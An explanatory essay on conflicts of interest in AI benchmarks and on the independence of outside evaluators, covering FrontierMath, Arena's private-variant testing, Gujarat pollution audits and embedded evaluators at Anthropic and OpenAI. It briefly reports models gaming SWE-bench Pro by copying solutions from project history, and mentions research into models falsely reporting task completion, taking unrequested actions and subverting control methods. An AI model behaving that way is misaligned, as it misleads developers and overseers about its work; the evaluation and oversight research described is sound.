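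OpenAI had a commercial reason to welcome this verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June for a different reason, which was that some models had gamed it by copying the correct solution from the project's history instead of solving the task. With a replacement test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook one of Anthropic's entries.

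An outside auditor also found that many of the tasks were unsolvable. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimates the share at 15 to 24 per cent. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's creators but received no reply. Because there was no appeal procedure, critics could only publish their complaints and hope that developers would stop using the test.

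## Conflicts of interest in AI benchmarks

OpenAI had something to gain when it stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro, but it was probably right about the test. A conflict of interest exists when someone trusted to judge has a stake in the result, whether or not the stake changes the judgement. The fact that a developer wrote or paid for a benchmark therefore doesn't show that its scores are wrong. Explaining why readers should trust the scores less takes a longer argument.

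### The argument and its premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer gains when its model gets a good score.
2. Writing a benchmark, paying for it or getting early access to it gives the developer some control over the tasks, the scoring or what the public learns.
3. That control can change the results even if nobody makes a false statement.
4. Readers cannot work out how much the results have changed, so they cannot correct for it.

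If all four are true, a score on a benchmark that the developer influenced is weaker evidence than the same score on an independent one, even if everyone involved is honest.

The premise that developers gain from high scores is the easiest to accept. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), labs that beat the best previous score win praise, downloads, citations and public trust. Developers also have a reason to want accurate tests, because their engineers need them to find out what works. But a developer can use an accurate test internally and advertise its score on a more flattering one. The premise also needs a small amendment for tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, where a low score may spare the developer from having to add safeguards.

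A developer's control over a benchmark varies widely from case to case. A developer that writes its own benchmark, as OpenAI did with HealthBench, chooses both the tasks and the marking scheme. If it only funds the benchmark, its control depends on the contract, and it could have none.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI created FrontierMath to test models on mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version. The full benchmark needed more money because over 60 mathematicians contributed to it. One outside estimate put the cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Epoch approached several funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

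Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes OpenAI's rights over the benchmark. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has access to all of the problems and to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch can test any company's model and publish the score, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else. A competitor can therefore have its model tested on FrontierMath but cannot study the problems as OpenAI can.

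Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal that the company was involved in FrontierMath. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of about 25 per cent. The first four versions of Epoch's paper did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released on 20 December, thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

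OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark became widely known in January 2025, after a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known who was paying. Epoch had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email each other about the problems, so that the problems would not leak. The mathematicians could reasonably have assumed that Epoch was trying to keep them from AI developers. Some commenters also thought that contributors had meant to help the public see dangerous progress coming, but had instead given one developer a better way to measure its own progress.

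Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the post that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch later stated that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if Epoch could say that an AI company was the sponsor but not which one. In that case, OpenAI was responsible for contributors not being told its name, and Epoch was responsible for many of them not knowing that an AI company was involved.

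Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI replied that it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had not trained on anything derived from it. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the o3 score when the company announced it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a set of problems held back from OpenAI. Besiroglu had written as if that set already existed, but Glazer said that Epoch was still developing it.

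There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. But a promise not to train on a test does not stop a company from using the test to choose between versions of a model. If a company builds twenty experimental versions, runs each on the test and continues with the one that scores highest, the final score is likely to overstate how well the model would do on new problems. OpenAI's denial covers this use as well, but outsiders cannot check it.

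Branford and Kraft go too far in thinking that a deal like this "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", because OpenAI did not write the problems and Epoch remained free to publish bad results for OpenAI's models. The contract's worst feature was OpenAI's control over disclosure. For the first month after the o3 announcement, most readers didn't know about OpenAI's access, so they could not take it into account.

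Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now notes beside them that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. However, only 12 of the problems are public, so a reader who distrusts a score still cannot rerun the test.

### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

Arena is a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023 as a research project, Chatbot Arena, at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, so that a win against a strong opponent counts for more. The scale resembles the one used for chess ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 votes in 100, while one with a 20-point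 lead should win about 53.

A model cannot memorise the answers because visitors keep asking new questions, but its developer can learn what voters like. The programmer Simon Willison observed that answers with bulleted lists or of a certain length tend to do better, although neither feature makes an answer more accurate.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" did extremely well on Arena, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, added the public version and announced a rule change. The public version did significantly worse, according to The Decoder.

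Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Arena had not made sure that the model on its leaderboard was the one customers could get. Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, so it could argue that it had not lied.

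### Choosing the best of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Llama 4 entry was one of many private variants that developers had tested on the Arena. They combined records of about 2 million Arena votes with a sample of comparisons they collected from the site between January and March 2025, which let them identify many of the unnamed models. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March. A developer could test several variants privately, release one and leave the others' scores unpublished.

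This can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good. Arena estimates each variant's strength from a limited number of votes, so every score contains some chance error. A developer that picks the highest score will usually pick a variant that was lucky. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the effect is

expected excess = standard deviation of the error × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

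With a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of scores fall within 10 points of the truth, the formula gives these results:

| Variants tested | Expected maximum of *n* draws | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few variants. Going from 1 to 10 adds 15 points, and going from 27 to 50 adds only 2.

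A standard deviation of ten points is realistic for a new entry. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of their own models without telling Arena they were the same. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95 per cent margins, the standard deviation is roughly 10. Four other models ranked between the two copies. The team also submitted two slightly different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

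Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that sees both scores before deciding which to publish can benefit from the noise by choosing the 1,069 over the 1,052.

Arena had a stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary of findings gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, gaining 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of 65, several times the chance error in their own experiment. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that such a result depends entirely on the spread the researchers assume. It also said they had mixed up chance error with real differences between variants,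 and that finding the best model is "part of a benchmark's job".

In Arena's own simulation, the effect was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. That matches the formula if the standard deviation is about 5 instead of 10, which is plausible once a model has collected many votes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes a score is based on and whether real differences between variants should count.

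Real differences between variants should count if the public gets the winning variant and if pleasing Arena's voters is the same as being a better model. The Llama 4 entry failed the first condition, and the second is doubtful. The Decoder quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who grew suspicious when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did less well in his own use. This is only an anecdote, but a variant that has learned to write longer lists would produce the same pattern.

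Arena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, since a variant's early luck will not last. The speed depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. It used to publish a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from private testing. Suppose these votes put the best of 27 variants 20 points too high. If Arena averages them with 2,000 new votes, the score is still about 10 points too high. After 18,000 new votes the excess is down to 2 points, but by then the launch announcement is long past and a newer model may have replaced this one.

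In response to the criticism, Arena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the mark, though in the example above it could still expect a score about 15 points too high.

Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so companies cannot just report their highest test result. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this disappointing, because a company can see the scores before choosing which variant to release. He wanted a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and their scores.

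### Equal rules and unequal data

Singh and colleagues complained that only a few favoured companies could test privately under an "unstated" policy. They found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Arena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said that a company that chooses to run fewer tests has not been treated unfairly, in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*.

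The lead researchers had their own conflict of interest. Several worked for Cohere, a developer with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than its competitors. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI. Some of these were part of the researchers' experiment. The conflict is a reason to check the findings, but Arena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 variants.

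An open policy can still favour large companies, because a university lab that can afford to train only one model doesn't benefit from being allowed to test 27. Open membership likewise favoured large companies in the vote on plastic conduit.

Private testing also gives developers data. Every comparison sends a visitor's request to two models, and a developer that runs its model on its own servers can keep all the requests the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34 per cent of all comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3 per cent.

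Arena disputed how the researchers had presented the open models' share and put it at 40.9 per cent. The researchers' figures add up to nearly as much, 38.6 per cent, but they counted fully open-source models, which had 8.9 per cent, separately from open-weight ones. Arena also explained that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. That is a sensible way to run a popular website, but it gives the leading companies more data that they can use to stay ahead.

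The data appear to be valuable. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the same training might help less on the real leaderboard. The experiment shows that a developer could learn to do well on Arena-style questions without building a much better model, but it doesn't show how many points OpenAI or Google gained, or whether they trained on the data.

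### Arena's investors and customers

Arena has since become a large business. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a $1.7 billion valuation, and another $200 million in October at $3.1 billion. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, and the other investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis and the investment arms of Salesforce and Dell.

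Arena's customers may matter more than its investors. The site is free to use, but since September 2025 Arena has sold detailed analyses of how models perform with its voters. *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, says Arena sells these analyses to AI labs and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the revenue from this service at $100 million a year by June 2026, up from $30 million in January.

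Arena says the industry needs a neutral third party. But it now takes money from companies it ranks, as UL did from manufacturers. Its paid analysis helps these companies understand the voters who decide the ranking. Customers don't buy a higher score, but they do get better information about how to earn one. Arena might also hesitate to introduce a rule that its largest customers dislike.

Arena has also started to rank models on alignment, using measures such as whether a model takes actions nobody asked for or falsely reports finishing a task. The conflict of interest therefore now concerns alignment as well as popularity.

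### Evidence that the conflict may matter less

In 2025, OpenAI published the first results of GDPval, its own test of professional tasks, and the best model was a competitor's, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. This is good evidence that OpenAI does not always rig or suppress its own tests. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's benchmarks in general, because outsiders cannot see the ones it decided not to publish. A developer may also accept losing when a benchmark first appears if it expects to win later on tasks that it chose.

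Developers often know more than anyone else about where models fail, and OpenAI gave Epoch technical advice as well as money. Without a developer's money, FrontierMath might have been much smaller or not existed at all, and a good test with a known conflict of interest may be more useful than no test.

Readers can correct for a developer's influence on some benchmarks, since a competitor or a university can rerun a public test and examine its questions for bias. But a rerun doesn't help if the model has already seen the answers. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites an early test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems from one website and none of ten recent ones. It had probably seen the older ones in training, so rerunning the test on them would have reproduced the misleading score.

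Another possible bias is that models find questions written by their own family easier. Chen and Liu (2026) could check for this in *SemVerBench*, which tests whether models can tell if a given software version satisfies a stated requirement, such as "later than 1.2". Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each proposed 60 of the 240 questions, and the remaining 60 came from official test suites. Software determined the correct answers, so no model marked its own work.

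None of the six models tested did significantly better on questions from its own family than on those from the other two. GPT-4.1 had the largest advantage, scoring 84.4 per cent on its own family's questions and 74.4 per cent on the others. Google's Gemini did significantly worse on its own family's questions, scoring 70.0 per cent against 83.9 per cent on the others.

This is only partly reassuring. With 60 questions in one group and 120 in the other, chance alone can easily produce a gap of around 12 points, so the test would often miss a real advantage of 10. The comparison also doesn't separate favouritism from difficulty, because if OpenAI's model had proposed easier questions, every model would have done better on them. With six models tested, one result as unusual as Gemini's could well be due to chance. More importantly, the models proposed questions on a narrow technical subject,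 whereas the usual worry is about a company's staff choosing tasks for a product they want to sell.

### Remedies

Researchers and critics have proposed several ways to reduce the problem, which attack different parts of the argument:

| Remedy | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| Disclosing funding, access and the number of variants tested | Readers cannot correct for the developer's influence |
| Giving the questions to a separate holder | The developer has control |
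| Private tasks with a public design | The developer has control; readers cannot correct for its influence |
| Limiting the number of entries | Control can change the results |
| Fixing the scoring rules in advance | Control can change the results |

None of them removes the developer's gain from a good score.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but its value depends on what the developer discloses. Knowing that OpenAI funded FrontierMath gives readers a reason to be careful but doesn't help them judge how careful to be. The number of variants behind an Arena score is more useful, because a reader who also knows the margin of error can use the formula above to estimate how much the score is inflated. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. Developers could then no longer hide their failures, but they might stop publicly testing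 the early versions that Arena's visitors enjoy trying.

A separate holder can keep the solutions, or the whole test, away from the developer. Epoch withholds only the solutions to its set of 50 problems. OpenAI receives the problems and could in theory pay mathematicians to solve them, though that would be a deliberate breach of trust. The set is also small. A model that can solve 25 per cent of such problems would score between about 13 and 37 per cent on 50 of them, nineteen times out of twenty. The set could therefore expose a model that had memorised most of the solutions, but not one that had unfairly gained a few points.

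Truong and colleagues recommend that benchmark organisers keep the questions, answers and exact scoring thresholds secret but publish what the test is supposed to measure and their evidence that it does so. They compare this with the SAT, a US college admission test, and with the face recognition tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST lets any company submit an algorithm, runs it on images the companies have never seen and publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of incentives, in which people who don't know exactly how a judge will weigh different qualities have to work on all of them.

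Test questions are harder to keep secret when testing chatbots than when testing students, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the company may be able to record them. The organisers therefore need to keep writing new ones. Whoever holds the secret questions can also have a conflict of interest. Scale AI runs private leaderboards but also sells training data to developers, so its customers might get practice material that resembles the test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends that governments and charities pay for continuing tests with hidden questions, run outside the leading AI companies.

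Limiting entries reduces the advantage of luck without requiring secrecy. Singh and colleagues suggest that each provider should test at most three variants at a time. In the example with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would score about 8 points too high, compared with 20 for the best of 27. But a company could still test three variants one week and another three the next, because this limit does not cap the total. A limit for each public release would be harder to get around.

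Medical researchers often register a trial before it starts, stating which outcome they will measure, so they cannot pick the most favourable one afterwards. A developer could similarly register the exact version of the model, the number of attempts at each task and the score it will report. If Arena had required Meta to register the version it was about to release, submitting a specially tuned one would have broken a clear rule. But registration does little if the developer already has the questions, because it can run the test privately and register only once it likes the result.

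## Independence of outside examiners

An outside examiner is an auditor, evaluator or inspector whom the company being examined does not employ. A company can use one to make its test results more believable. But an outside examiner may still not be free to report bad news. UL's engineers and the auditors who visit certified forests, for example, work for organisations that depend on fees from the companies they judge.

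### The parts of independence

An outside examiner's independence depends on who chooses the examiner, who pays, who grants access, who may publish, and what job or contract may follow. A company that chooses its own examiner can pick one known for leniency. If it also pays, it can hire a different one after a bad report. It can withhold important records if it controls access, and a contract may let it edit or block the report. Even without these powers, the company may influence an examiner who hopes for another invitation or a job.

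An examiner can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. UL charged the same fee whether or not a product passed, but it still needed manufacturers to keep submitting products. Epoch AI was free to publish bad scores for OpenAI's models but needed permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for the test. An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company may still depend on that company for access to unreleased models.

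### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change what examiners report comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and sent the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included sensible safeguards. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for a false report.

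Before the experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable despite the safeguards. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements.

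The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system, which worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
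- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the others $800 or $700.

The colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with real pollution there. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant. The re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors had also placed 73 per cent of the particulate readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the re-checks put only 19 per cent in that range. The difference shows that the auditors were inventing numbers. If plants had aimed for that range to save money, or the regulator had set the limit to suit them, the re-checks would have found the same cluster of readings there.

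| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

False passes fell by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the re-checks found. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that the same firms reported more truthfully at plants that could not choose or pay them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

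Average pollution from the plants under the new system then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Accurate reports put these plants at the most risk, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants that submitted audits had their electricity or water cut off at least once. Accurate audits might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to act on them.

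The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because doing the work properly cost an auditor about $520 more per audit and the fee rose by only about $420. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms also depended on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the measurements, and re-checks would achieve little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

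Credit ratings suggest that the problem extends beyond Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research comparing ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies plausibly had more business at stake.

Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill found a similar pattern in a 2016 analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international companies. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, and when an auditor had been to the factory before. All-male teams and teams with less experience or training also reported fewer violations. The auditors were not assigned at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways. But the finding about repeat visits is a reason for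 caution about examiners who spend months inside one company.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies admit "embedded" evaluators, outside examiners who work inside the company with employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun this arrangement with METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models.

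Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the results, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

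METR did its first large assessment under these conditions between August and late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill use of their models. The tokens were a much smaller benefit than a fee, since METR mostly used them to analyse Anthropic's data.

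Anthropic still chose METR and decides whether it can stay. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. The comparison is fair, but an accountant is easier to replace, because few people understand AI models well enough to examine them and many of those people know each other.

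Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. A bank cannot remove its supervisor, but Anthropic could end METR's access after an unfavorable report. METR has some protection because Anthropic invited it publicly and would be embarrassed to end the access. However, the company could more easily narrow the access or let the arrangement lapse.

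Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's October announcement says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has many other clients, so it might survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small evaluator would. But it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when they are confident that AI is safe.

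A common fund would bring AI closer to the Gujarat system. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into one, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. Evaluators would no longer rely on a single company for their fees. But in Gujarat the plants did not run the fund and could not choose their auditors. If AI companies controlled the fund together, an evaluator that was strict with all of them might still lose its income.

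### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge.

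| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the examiner | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Money and resources | No payment to METR for its first large assessment; free tokens | OpenAI provides tools and computing power for Apollo's tests |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, according to the topic |
| Scope | Broad assessments of risk | An agreed topic for each assessor |
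| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove confidential information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. They will examine whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

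METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for success. METR sets its own priorities within that run. An agreed scope can let an examiner study one thing properly, and choosing the largest run makes it harder for OpenAI to offer one with unusually little misbehaviour. But if the worst problem is in a different run, METR may never see it, whereas someone with employee-like access might hear about it in casual conversation with staff.

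Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and the records do not show it, Apollo cannot report it. The rule protects OpenAI against misunderstandings and gossip, but it can also prevent Apollo from reporting the most useful information employees can give an examiner, which is what the records leave out.

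Apollo has the right to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits its own conclusions. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. These rights help readers judge how far to trust the remaining text when evidence is missing. OpenAI's protocols also provide for disclosing conflicts of interest and for "cool off" periods, which usually restrict moves between an examiner and the company it examines.

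Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible takeover is still an unusually large potential reward for an assessor.

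### Criticism from an examiner with access

METR has shown that an examiner with privileged access can still criticise the company it examines. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in February. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

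Much of Anthropic's case relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and pointed out that people tend to give unreliable answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR thought the argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

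METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that METR had seen and the public had not: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what was wrong before the company fixed it.

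However, other evidence about what the model could do led METR to agree that the risk was very low. The review therefore shows that METR was willing to call Anthropic's reasoning poor, but not what would happen if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

METR's next criticism depended even more on access. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with both 1.2 and 1.97, and only someone who had read the private version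 could tell which was closer to the company's estimate.

### What the public cannot check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows how little readers may learn from an examiner's report. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

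METR disclosed this prominently and included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Such restrictions had affected its earlier work much less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the November redactions. The company replied in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), that it would not provide the full report or the missing information. It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

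Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. There is also no sign that it used them to hide an embarrassing conclusion. It broadly agreed with METR's findings, and a report of rapid progress is partly good news for a company preparing to sell shares.

The main drawback is that nobody can repeat METR's work. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a few days later, and auditors reported more truthfully when they knew this might happen. At Anthropic, a second examiner would need the same confidential data and would have to make the same difficult judgements about it. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic could partly address this by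 letting another evaluator re-check a random sample of METR's conclusions under the same confidentiality rules.

### The evaluators' own standard

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* bars the company that provides an AI system from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to its work. A checklist covers particular conflicts, such as equity in the company or staff who also work there.

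In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) calls AEF-1 full of loopholes. An earlier post had criticised the forum's members for their ties to the AI industry through rich donors and former employees, and people involved in the forum had responded by pointing to AEF-1.

The clearest loophole is in the checklist's employment question, which covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously" work for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can therefore answer no. Scientific journals commonly consider past interests too. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before an article's submission as relevant.

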